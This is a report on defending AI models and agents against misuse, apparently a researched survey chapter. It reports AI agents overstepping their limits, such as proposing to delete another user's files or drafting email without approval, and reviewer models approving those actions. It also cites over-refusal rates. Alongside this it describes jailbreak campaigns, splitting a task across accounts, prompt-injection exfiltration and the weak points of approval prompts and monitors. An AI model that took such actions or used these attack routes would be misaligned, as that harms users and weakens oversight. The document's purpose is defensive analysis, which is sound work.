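For the first test, Sharma and colleagues recruited testers through HackerOne, a company that pays people to find security flaws. About 183 people actively took part and spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions, for rewards of up to $15,000. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. None of the 113 reports submitted answered all ten questions. Many of the better ones exploited the grading, for example with very long answers that scored points but had little practical use.

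This prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for a commercial product. The researchers then built a cheaper version with a longer list of permitted topics and tested it on thousands of automatically generated jailbreaks about chemical weapons. Attacks succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. The prompts were written in advance, and the researchers had left out any that failed on a model with no refusal training, which partly explains why the 86% is so high. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, the classifiers raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which could have been due to chance. They added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

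A public demonstration in February 2025 was a harder test. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people got past at least the first of eight questions about chemical weapons and spent a combined 3,700 hours or so trying. The system held for five days, but in the last two days of the demonstration, four participants got detailed answers to all eight questions. Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak.

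### Tests of the later version

The exchange classifier used 50% more compute than the separate classifiers, so Cunningham and colleagues added a lighter check in front of it. This first check screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to the exchange classifier, which is more accurate and makes the decision. Because the first check refuses nothing itself, it can raise many false alarms without annoying users. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI also uses two stages, but its first stage only checks whether the exchange is about a sensitive topic, such as biology.

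In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a formula that adds up the model's own internal numbers with learned weights. The model computes these numbers anyway, so the probe costs almost nothing. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the system then combines the two scores:

z = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier)

If the probe gives a score of 3 and the classifier gives −2, the result is 0.75, so a low score from one can largely cancel a strong alarm from the other. Combining them works well because they tend to make different mistakes.

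The probe was difficult to train because each label applies to a whole conversation, but the probe gives a score after every token. A harmful conversation and a harmless one may start with the same polite sentences, and ordinary training would push the probe towards giving that opening a 50% chance of harm. Cunningham and colleagues instead gave the most weight to the tokens where the probe was most confident of harm, so it could score the opening as harmless and react only when the harmful part began. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens in training so that a single alarming word would not stop an answer.

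The table compares four systems that Anthropic had human testers attack. A serious weakness is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| System | Serious weaknesses found | Share of real traffic refused | Computing cost (first row = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% | 100 |
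| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Probe, then classifier | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The clearest improvement is that the final system needs less extra computation, which Anthropic puts at about 1%. The gain in security is less certain because so few attacks succeeded. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up 3.7 serious weaknesses on average, with about a 12% chance of turning up one or none. The systems also protected different models, and the questions and rewards changed between tests.

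In the like-for-like comparison above, refusals fell by about a third, and the final system refuses slightly more often than the two before it. Anthropic's announcement gives a larger drop of 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% figure comes from a different system and a small sample. Some of the refused requests were presumably real attempts at misuse, so the share of requests wrongly refused is a little lower than the refusal rate.

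Testers spent about 1,700 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak, and the one serious weakness took 30 hours to find. Nobody in the paid programme had found a universal jailbreak for the two-classifier system either, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and considerable effort. A well-equipped group could therefore find a jailbreak that paid volunteers missed.

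### How other developers compare

In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI tested the safeguards of four leading models. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) combined 67 publicly known or slightly adapted techniques into jailbreaks, choosing 1,000 combinations at random and 500 with expert guidance. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded more than 75% of the time in at least one of five fields, which covered cyberattacks and weapons capable of mass casualties.

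| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random (of 1,000) | Universal jailbreaks, expert-guided (of 500) | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

More than three-quarters of the expert-guided jailbreaks worked on Grok 4.5. A newer model isn't necessarily safer. Grok 4.5 resisted all the biological jailbreaks that had worked on Grok 4.3, but it did the same or worse in the other four fields.

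The zeros are weaker evidence than they look. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, the share of all combinations that work could still be as high as about 0.3%, and the techniques allow more than 100 million combinations. Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that change in response to the model's answers, the kind Nasr and colleagues used to break most of the defences they tested. The comparison covers all of each company's safeguards, including the model's own training, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the screens.

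Even so, a difference this large matters for public safety. Someone whom Claude refuses can spend an afternoon and $58 jailbreaking a competitor's model instead. A strict screen at one company protects the public much less if another company's model is easy to jailbreak and nearly as capable.

### Harm that the text does not show

A medical student, a drug company and a poisoner might use exactly the same words to ask how a toxin damages cells. A check on the text alone can't tell them apart, just as it can't tell a 13-year-old who types "34" from a 34-year-old. A developer can only choose whether to refuse more legitimate users or answer more malicious ones, or look for other evidence about who is asking.

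That choice burdens a small group of users. Suppose 1% of requests concern biology, and the screen refuses 0.05% of all requests, all of them about biology. It then refuses one biology request in 20, although the average refusal rate across all users looks negligible. Sharma and colleagues also found that their classifiers increased refusals more for chemistry questions than for others.

In August 2026 Anthropic changed the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 because they had blocked too many harmless biology questions. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the change cut biology blocks by about 85%, so most of the earlier blocks were unnecessary by Anthropic's own standards. The model still doesn't answer questions in fields such as virology and toxicology, where the same knowledge serves both medicine and weapons. IT之家's *Anthropic优化Claude Fable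 5模型生物安全机制，减少85%误拦截* (2026) adds that professional biology research and drug development remain restricted, which means that some people with very good reasons to ask are still blocked.

An attacker can also split a harmful task into parts that look harmless. An exchange classifier may detect this if the parts appear in one conversation, but not if the attacker spreads them over several conversations, accounts or companies. Lowering the threshold enough to catch each part would also block everyone who asks the same questions for ordinary reasons. Splitting a task takes some expertise, because the attacker has to know which parts to ask for and how to combine the answers, so this method is least useful to novices, the people these screens are mainly meant to stop.

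Screens offer no protection when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, because anyone with enough computing power can then run the model without the screen. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. On those figures, a perfect screen on the best closed models would keep attackers from getting a given level of hacking ability for about half a year. That may be long enough to fix many of the flaws they would have exploited, but the gap seems to be shrinking and may be different in biology.

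### What a refusal reveals

When a filter blocks a student's question about pesticide poisoning, the student needs to know that it was blocked by a filter and which topic triggered it, so they can rephrase the question or look elsewhere. But a refusal also helps an attacker, who learns that this wording doesn't work, just as an error message can help an attacker by giving the limits of an age field. When an output classifier stops an answer midway, the attacker gets a further hint from where the text stops.

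However, attackers can't learn from a refusal whether the answers they do get are correct. In the 2025 demonstration, an automatic grader showed participants whether an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic points out that a real attacker would have to try out the instructions to find this out. The demonstration therefore made the attack easier than it would be in practice.

A sensible compromise is to name the restricted topic and say what the model can still help with, but withhold the score and the phrase that triggered the block. Honest users rarely need those details, and they greatly help an automated search for a jailbreak. Another option is a milder response than a refusal. IT之家 describes Fable 5 as downgrading a blocked biology request, which presumably means the user still gets an answer, but a less capable one. If the system does this without telling the user, an attacker learns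 less, but an honest user may mistake a weak answer for the best one available.

### Reviewing accounts as well as messages

Messages to staff can contain much more than messages to users, such as the full exchange, the score, and what else the account has triggered. The account's history is especially useful because dangerous requests are so rare that most single alarms will be false. Anthropic suggests investigating users who repeatedly set off the classifiers, and updating the classifiers if those users have found a weakness. It did neither during the demonstration, and the classifiers stayed the same all week.

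Suppose a screen wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless requests, and staff review any account with three flags in a month. A user who makes 200 requests a month will get 0.1 false flags on average. If the flags are independent, only about one such user in 6,500 will reach three. But a biologist who makes as many requests and has 5% of them wrongly flagged will get ten on average, and is almost certain to come under review. Repeated flags therefore help staff tell attackers from the general public, but are much less useful for telling them from honest specialists. For that, staff have to read the conversations, and specialists may reasonably object to strangers reading their unpublished research.

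Review can also connect harmless-looking parts of one project if they come from the same account. It usually happens after the model has answered, so it's too late to stop the first steps, but closing the account can prevent later ones, at least until the attacker opens another.

Anthropic caught several scientists and state-backed research groups using Claude for potentially dangerous biological research, according to Leong's (2026) *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*, which covers a report the company published in September 2026. In at least five cases, suspects had got round Claude's regional access restrictions, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic says it blocked state-sponsored attempts to use Claude for bioweapons research* (2026). Many of these people's questions probably looked like normal research when taken one at a time. The report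 can't show how many others went unnoticed.

### Anthropic's pause on new releases

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive disclosed in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. The classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", according to a passage quoted in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026).

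This pause is separate from another decision in the same essay, to delay the initial training of Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks, until January. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that the delay is meant to improve security and alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches human values and intentions). Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, noted on 3 December that the delay does not affect models already on sale.

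The release pause depends on the quality of the filters, and the passage Johnson quotes gives no end date. A good test result can go out of date even if the classifier works exactly as before. A jailbreak that takes 30 hours to find may not be worth the trouble if the model's answers are little better than a textbook's. If the next model could guide a novice through the whole process, many more people would be willing to spend the 30 hours.

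## Does asking a person to approve an agent's actions prevent manipulation?

Once an agent has emailed a confidential file to a stranger, reviewing what it did can't undo the harm. Many products therefore make an agent stop before certain actions and ask a person to allow or refuse them. These approval prompts prevent some harm, but people approve nearly all the actions they are asked about. In three studies from 2026, participants approved between 24% and 86% of harmful or unrequested actions, depending partly on what the prompt showed.

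### From proposal to prompt

An agent proposes a specific operation, such as running a command or sending an email, and the software around the model sorts the proposal by risk before it runs. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes one order for doing this. Deny rules first block some actions outright, then allow rules let low-risk actions go ahead. Everything else goes to a person, who sees a prompt and allows or refuses the action. After a refusal, the agent can look for another way to do the task.

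An action's risk depends on how much damage it could do and whether anyone could undo it. Searching a folder changes nothing, so asking for approval would only waste the user's time. A user can easily delete a draft email but can't reliably recall one after sending it.

### What the prompt has to show

Suppose a user asks an agent to email only the quarterly invoice totals to the company's auditor. The agent reads a supplier's email that contains a planted instruction. It then copies the full invoices into a file called report.csv and proposes to send the file to an unknown address.

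A user who expects an email to go out has no reason to refuse a prompt that reads "Allow this action?" and needs much more information to make a decision. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), some products' prompts contain no more than that question, and most show only a raw command on a single line.

| Part of the prompt | What it should show | What the user can notice |
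|---|---|---|
| Original request | "Send the auditor the totals only" | the limit they set |
| Action | send one email with one attachment | they can't undo it |
| Recipient | the full address, with a note that it isn't in the user's contacts | it isn't the auditor's address |
| Source of the address | a supplier's note that the agent opened earlier | they didn't supply it |
| Attachment | report.csv, built from 214 rows of supplier invoices | it contains more than totals |

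The address alone should be enough to stop this email. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder case, in which the agent sends the file to the real auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, and only the file's history shows that the email breaks the user's instruction.

Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers judge 12 proposed actions each, half of them harmful. Each volunteer used one of four prompts.

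| What the prompt showed | Harmful actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's instruction and a log of earlier steps | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect in one statement | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Adding a single statement of the combined effect, such as that the attachment came from raw invoice rows, seemed to help further. But only 20 people used each prompt, so the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. The statement made no difference when the harm depended on a series of earlier steps. These volunteers also had more reason to be suspicious than most users, who rarely see a harmful proposal.

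### How people respond in practice

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, accepted 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). By August the figure was 97%, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless, so a careful user would also approve most of them. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, perhaps because they read plans more closely or have stronger opinions about them.

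Anthropic tested whether people notice a dangerous command by having 1,053 paid testers work on programming tasks and replacing one approval prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic reviewer, a second model that checks each action, blocked 89% of the same commands.

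The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic was also testing a feature that it later promoted. Still, real users would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did to match the reviewer.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people who don't work in software supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Those who decided on each action individually blocked 60% of the seven and spent about eight seconds per action. None of the seven was an attack, and some might have been welcome. For example, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 35% let it read private messages.

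### Asking often or asking rarely

A person who sees every action can stop harm that no rule covers, and may have information the software lacks, such as whether an old timesheet still matters. Checks during a task can also catch ordinary mistakes before later steps build on them. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, compared checks at chosen points in a task with a single check at the end. Their method places checks to minimise the expected total time spent checking the work, finding an error, correcting it and redoing the later steps. This made tasks 13.5% faster on average, and 39 of the 48 participants preferred it. But nobody had to approve every step, and one user interviewed earlier said they would rather do the work themselves than check each step.

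People who face too many prompts often turn them off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents harming files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, actions went ahead on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For instance, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do.

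Users may catch more harm when they see fewer prompts, even if the sorting is imperfect. Suppose one of an agent's 100 actions is harmful. Assume a user who sees all 100 prompts has a 5% chance of catching it, the late-session figure from Anthropic's test, and a user who sees only ten has a 17% chance, the early-session figure. If the sorting puts the harmful action among those ten 90% of the time, the user catches it about 15% of the time (0.9 × 17%), three times as often as with 100 prompts. The two approaches would break even if the sorting included the harmful action about 30% of the time.

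This calculation assumes that answering prompts makes people less careful. In Yan's study, a smaller reduction in prompts didn't make people stricter. For one group, a model allowed eight of the 18 actions and referred the other ten to the user, including all seven that went beyond the user's request. Users approved 46% of those seven, compared with 40% in the group that saw every action. However, 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone.

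Developers can also limit what the agent can reach, so that fewer actions need approval. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that a sandbox, which confines the agent within set boundaries, cut permission prompts by 84% in the company's own use.

### Fixed rules

A fixed rule gives the same answer every time, and planted text cannot change that answer. But users often write rules that are far too broad. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizeable minority of users at OpenAI let its programming agent, Codex, run any command beginning with "python". Because Python is a programming language, this rule lets the agent do almost anything.

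Rules about consequences, such as "never delete anything", are easier for most people to understand, but the software has to identify which tools delete things. Yan had a language model label tools from their descriptions, then simulated "never" rules based on those labels. The rules missed 14% of the tools they should have stopped and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced the share of missed tools to 11% but raised the share wrongly stopped to 7%.

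People also hesitate to commit to a rule in advance. When 35 of Yan's participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, they chose "ask" 81% of the time. They then approved 67% of the unrequested actions that reached them as prompts. This group blocked 40% of unrequested actions, while people without rules, who reviewed every action individually, blocked 60%. Setting rules may have made people feel safer than they were. The groups may also have differed in other ways, because Yan assigned some later recruits directly to the rules group instead of at random.

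### A second model as the reviewer

An automatic reviewer can judge each action in context and involve the user only when necessary. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 Codex actions at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. The reviewer approved all but seven of the other 720. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and asked the user about the remaining three, so the user saw three prompts instead of 720.

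In artificial tests, OpenAI's reviewer missed about 10% of cases where the agent went too far and under 1% of prompt injections in three main categories. It also refused 0.9% of a sample of real requests that users had approved.

Anthropic's reviewer works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking, and the second reasons about what the first flags. Adding the second stage cut false positives on real traffic from 8.5% to 0.4%, but raised the share of real overeager actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%. The test had only 52 such actions, so the true figure could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. The reviewer sees the user's messages and the proposed actions. It does not see the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision, or the tool outputs, which might contain an injection.

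Both companies tested their own reviewers. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) independently tested three products on maintenance tasks and got much worse results. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files but didn't say that it could delete only the user's own. The agent proposed deleting someone else's files, and the reviewer approved. Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating its limits and had the reviewers judge the same actions again.

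| Reviewer | Unauthorised actions approved, original request | Unauthorised actions approved, limits stated | Authorised actions blocked, original request | Authorised actions blocked, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Of the 143 unauthorised actions, 132 broke rules that appeared in neither the request nor the earlier tool outputs. A stronger model doesn't solve this, because the rules are missing from its input. The person who made the request often knows them, so there is good reason to ask that person when a request is vague. Stating the rules at the start is even better. When the agents themselves received the extra sentence, they proposed no unauthorised actions in 384 runs.

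Anthropic found a similar weakness in its own reviewer. In most of the misses it examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

There is less evidence about deliberate attacks. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside tester, to run 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. No attacks succeeded against three Claude models with the automatic reviewer on, while 5.8% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's reviewer. But the attacks rarely worked on recent Claude models even without a reviewer (0.09% on average), so the test can't show how much protection the reviewer adds. Trajectory Labs had also tuned the attacks to an older Claude model rather than adapting them to the systems it tested.

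In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five commercial agents and found that they tended to offer either constant prompts or an automatic reviewer that users could barely see or control. In the Claude chatbot, the model sometimes created an email draft without asking, even under a setting called "Needs approval".

Anthropic made automatic review the default for most individual Claude Code users in August 2026, but it still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. Someone who carefully examines one such change may do much better than the testers who clicked through dozens of prompts.

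### Executing exactly what the person approved

An attacker may influence what the person sees if the prompt uses text from the model or from a web page. The remedy is to build the prompt from the operation itself. Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifiable Action Card*, do this for an agent that uses a web browser:

1. Before the agent submits a form, ordinary program code reads the recipient, amount, file and destination from the form itself. It ignores the button's label and the model's summary.
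2. The code compares these details with the user's request. It raises a warning if the user never mentioned the recipient or amount, or asked only for information. If everything matches, the user gets a simpler prompt.
3. The browser shows the details in its own interface, which the web page can't change, and makes "Deny" the default.
4. If the user approves, the code records the recipient and amount. It checks them again as the request leaves the browser, and cancels the action and asks again if either has changed.

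The fourth step matters because a page can change while the user is reading the prompt. In the invoice example, the same principle would mean recording the address and a digital fingerprint of report.csv, so the agent couldn't use the approval to send a different file or write to someone else.

Irshad and colleagues tested the system on 24 scenarios with several language models. Attacks succeeded 68% to 100% of the time without it, depending on the model, and never with it. The agents completed 78% of the legitimate tasks, and the system wrongly blocked none. However, a program simulated the user and reliably compared the prompt with the request. The test therefore shows that the prompt contained the facts needed to refuse, but not that people would use them.

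Hossain and colleagues' volunteers also had accurate facts, and with the best prompt they still approved 24% of harmful actions. If an agent proposed five such actions and the decisions were independent, volunteers would approve at least one about 75% of the time. Stopping the agent after a few refusals reduces this risk. Anthropic's automatic reviewer hands control to the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session.

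Software can also block some actions without asking anyone. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records which sources went into each file, so report.csv stays linked to the invoices even after the agent renames it. The monitor flagged 107 of 120 forbidden actions and wrongly flagged five of 120 permitted ones. When it could block actions, the share of attacked runs in which an agent did something forbidden fell from 43% to 5% for one small model and from 48% to 6% for another, but the agents completed slightly fewer legitimate tasks.

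The monitor labels an action "unknown" if its records are incomplete. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending these cases to a person, with a note of what is missing. In the invoice example, the software could block every attempt to send raw invoices, and prompt the user only when its records don't show where a file's contents came from.

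## What limits the harm when a bad input gets through?

Some attacks will get past both the detectors and the people who approve an agent's actions. The harm then depends on what the agent can do. Developers can withhold tools from a model that reads untrusted text, and have ordinary code check each action before it happens. These limits hold however persuasive the attacker's text is, but they stop agents from finishing some legitimate tasks.

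### Giving the model no more power than the text's author

A model that reads text from someone should have no more power than that person. David C takes this rule from an online exchange between Baibhav Bista and Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection".

Suppose an assistant summarises incoming email. Anyone can send an email, so the model that reads it should have no more access than a stranger, who can't read the rest of the inbox, delete messages or write in the user's name. The developer would have an ordinary program fetch the emails, pass them to the model one at a time, and display each summary. If an email contained an instruction to forward every invoice to an outside address, the model couldn't follow it, because it would have no tool for sending email and no access to the other messages.

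The attacker can still make the summary of that one email false, but can't change the summary of a message from the user's boss. A model that read the whole inbox at once would be riskier, even without tools. The attacker could get it to add an image to its summary and put private data from other emails in the image's web address. The attacker's server would receive the data as soon as the image loaded. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes the same kind of leak in a customer-service chatbot.

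This rule is stricter than least privilege, the older principle that each part of a system gets only the permissions its job requires. An assistant that answers email has to send email, so least privilege allows this, even though the assistant reads text from strangers. Such an assistant needs checks on what it sends.

### Checking actions instead of text

A model acts by producing a tool call, which contains a tool's name and a value for each of its inputs. A program outside the model can check the call before running it. Suppose a user asks an assistant to pay this month's electricity bill, and a planted instruction makes it propose paying a thief instead.

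| Part of the call | Proposed value | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | send payment | the user asked for a payment | pass |
| Amount | 84.20 | number above 0 and up to 200 | pass |
| Payee | unfamiliar account | on the user's list of payees | fail |

Checking an account number against a list is much easier than judging free text, because an attacker can word an instruction in endless ways but the number is either on the list or not. The check also doesn't depend on why the model proposed the payment, so it catches mistakes as well as attacks. But the program has to check every call, a principle that *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls complete mediation.

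Comparing a call with the user's task is harder. The gateway in *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* (2026) allows high-risk actions, such as deleting or cancelling, only if the user's request contains a matching word. This protects a user who asked for a summary. But if the user asked the assistant to cancel one meeting, an injection could get it to cancel another. *ActGov* (2026) has narrower rules, including one that blocks a chat message if it contains links unrelated to the task.

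Some rules need a record of earlier steps, such as a rule that a payee's details must come from an approved source. According to *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), such rules cannot check what free text means. If a forged bill names the real electricity company but gives the amount due as 184.20 instead of 84.20, the payment passes every check in the table.

Tests show that policy checks can miss harmful actions the policy allows. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a system that turns written policies into checks on tool calls. On simulated banking tasks, it cut the attack success rate from 44–47% to zero with two models. Some injected payments still went to payees the user already knew, but the benchmark didn't count these as successful attacks. In a travel task, an injection made the agent email the user's passport and card numbers to an address from the user's own request,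 and the policy did not forbid this.

### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

In 2023 Willison proposed using two models, one that plans and uses tools and another that reads untrusted text but has no tools. In 2025 Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich introduced CaMeL, which adds rules about where data may go. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, gives the example of a user who wants to send Bob a document that Bob requested at a meeting. The meeting notes contain both Bob's address and the document's name.

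1. The planning model reads only the user's request and writes a short program: find the notes, extract the address and the document's name, fetch the document, and send it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs something from the notes, the interpreter gives them to the second model. This model returns a value, such as an email address, which the interpreter stores without showing it to the planning model.
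4. The interpreter tags each value. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), the tags record where the value came from and who may read it. A value derived from another inherits its tags.
5. Before each tool call, a rule checks the tags and allows or denies the call. If the rule doesn't recognise Bob's address, the system can ask the user.

If an attacker adds a line to the notes telling the assistant to email every file to a stranger, the second model reads the line but can't send anything. The planning model never receives it, so the line can't add a step to the program. This resembles a parameterised query, which fixes a database command before the visitor's text arrives.

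The attacker could instead make the second model return the stranger's address as Bob's. Willison acknowledges that his original design had no defence against this. In CaMeL, the tags show that the address came from the notes, so a rule can stop the email.

### The tasks CaMeL loses

AgentDojo, the most common benchmark for such defences, has 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, banking, travel and chat software. The CaMeL paper says, in a passage Willison quotes, that its approach effectively solves the benchmark. Later tests support the security claim, but they also show that the system fails to complete many tasks when the defence is in place.

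In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks with and without its data rules. *SecureClaw* (2026) compares an adapted version of CaMeL with Progent, which limits the tools an agent may use. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) divided each AgentDojo task among several agents and ran CaMeL on each agent, without data rules.

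| Test | Tasks completed, comparison | Tasks completed, CaMeL | Attack success against CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking (Garby and colleagues) | 67–71%, data rules off | 37.5%, data rules on | 0% |
| All tasks (*SecureClaw*) | 61%, Progent | 30% | 0% |
| Several agents, GPT-5.5 (Peters-Gill and colleagues) | 87%, no defence | 73% | 0% |
| Several agents, GPT-4.1 (Peters-Gill and colleagues) | 78%, no defence | 38% | 0.5% |

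With the data rules on, the agent completes about 5 fewer of the 16 banking tasks, though the exact share is uncertain with so few tasks. Some of these tasks require the agent to act on untrusted data. For example, an agent can't pay a bill in a file without using the file to decide where the money goes. With the rules off, attacks succeeded in 5 of 622 runs. In two of these, the user had asked the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely, and the planning model had written a program that would call whichever tool was named in the file.

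Even without data rules, CaMeL loses tasks because the planning model has to commit to a program before it sees any results. Stronger models generally lose fewer. GPT-5.5 lost 13 of the 97 tasks, while GPT-4.1 lost 39. CaMeL cut the attack success rate against GPT-4.1 from 36% to 0.5%. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, so in this test it lost tasks for no gain in security. But the attacks were fixed in advance, and Peters-Gill and colleagues note that adaptive attackers have succeeded against every leading model in a large public competition.

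AgentDojo may also make CaMeL look more useful than it is. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan partway through. They wrote 60 tasks that all require this, and included helpful instructions in the material the agent reads, such as a request to log in before paying. The table gives their results with GPT-4o.

| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Attack success |
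|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 38% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (detector) | 60% | 27% |
| Protect AI (detector) | 0% | 1% |
| Progent | 7% | 2% |
| DRIFT | 30% | 1% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% |

CaMeL completed none of the tasks with any of the four models in the main test. Its perfect security there means little, because an agent that completes no tasks is easy to protect. DRIFT, which also starts with a plan but checks whether departures from it are legitimate, completed more than half as many tasks as the undefended agent. Li and colleagues told the agents not to ask for confirmation, so blocked tasks could not be rescued that way.

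### Designs for narrower jobs

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents can be reliably secure with current language models. They recommend building agents for specific jobs, and describe six design patterns to stop untrusted text from triggering harmful actions once a model has read it.

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | the model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | make a malicious request that triggers a listed action |
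| Plan, then execute | the model fixes its actions before reading any data | change their content, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | a separate model reads each document and returns a limited answer, such as yes or no | change the answer for that document |
| Dual LLM | the planning model handles untrusted data only by reference | falsify the data |
| Code, then execute | the model writes a program first, as in CaMeL | falsify the data the program uses |
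| Context minimisation | the system removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | influence the search that the request started |

Map-reduce suits a recruiter whose candidates hide instructions in their CVs. A separate model reads each CV and fills in fixed fields, such as years of experience and highest degree, and ordinary code ranks the candidates. Hidden text can improve its author's own ranking, but it can't make the model reject everyone else. A candidate could also improve their ranking by lying on the CV, so the recruiter still has to check the facts.

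Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect an email assistant that follows a fixed plan to keep most of its usefulness, because a stranger's email should rarely determine which actions it takes. But if the user is replying to the attacker, a hidden instruction could still make the assistant search for confidential information and include it in the reply, perhaps in invisible characters. Limiting what the assistant can search when writing that reply would reduce the damage.

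### Gaps between protected parts

Protecting each agent separately doesn't protect a group of them. In one test by Peters-Gill and colleagues, a user asked a coordinating agent to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. The applicant database contained an instruction to email the data to an outsider. The coordinator treated the summary as untrusted data, but then passed it to a messaging agent within a message. The messaging agent treated the whole message as its user's request, and its planning model added the email to its plan.

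The remedy is to send instructions and data in separate fields and let the next planning model read only the instructions. With this change, no attack in the multi-agent test succeeded with any of five models, but GPT-5.5's completion rate fell further, from 73% to 66%.

Secrets can also leak when a defence tracks data incorrectly. Garby and colleagues show how a program can reveal a secret through a step it skips. Suppose a program labels a customer "rich", changes the label if the balance is below $10,000, and sends an email if the label is still "rich". If the customer has at least $10,000, the program never changes the label, so CaMeL doesn't connect the label to the secret balance and allows the email.

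Their own system, Randori, tracks such cases, and they used the proof checker Lean to verify its guarantees. Randori completed roughly twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL with data rules, partly because its plans can explicitly mark a piece of untrusted data as trusted. Attacks succeeded in only 2 of 1,296 attacked runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to pay whatever a file specified, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents.

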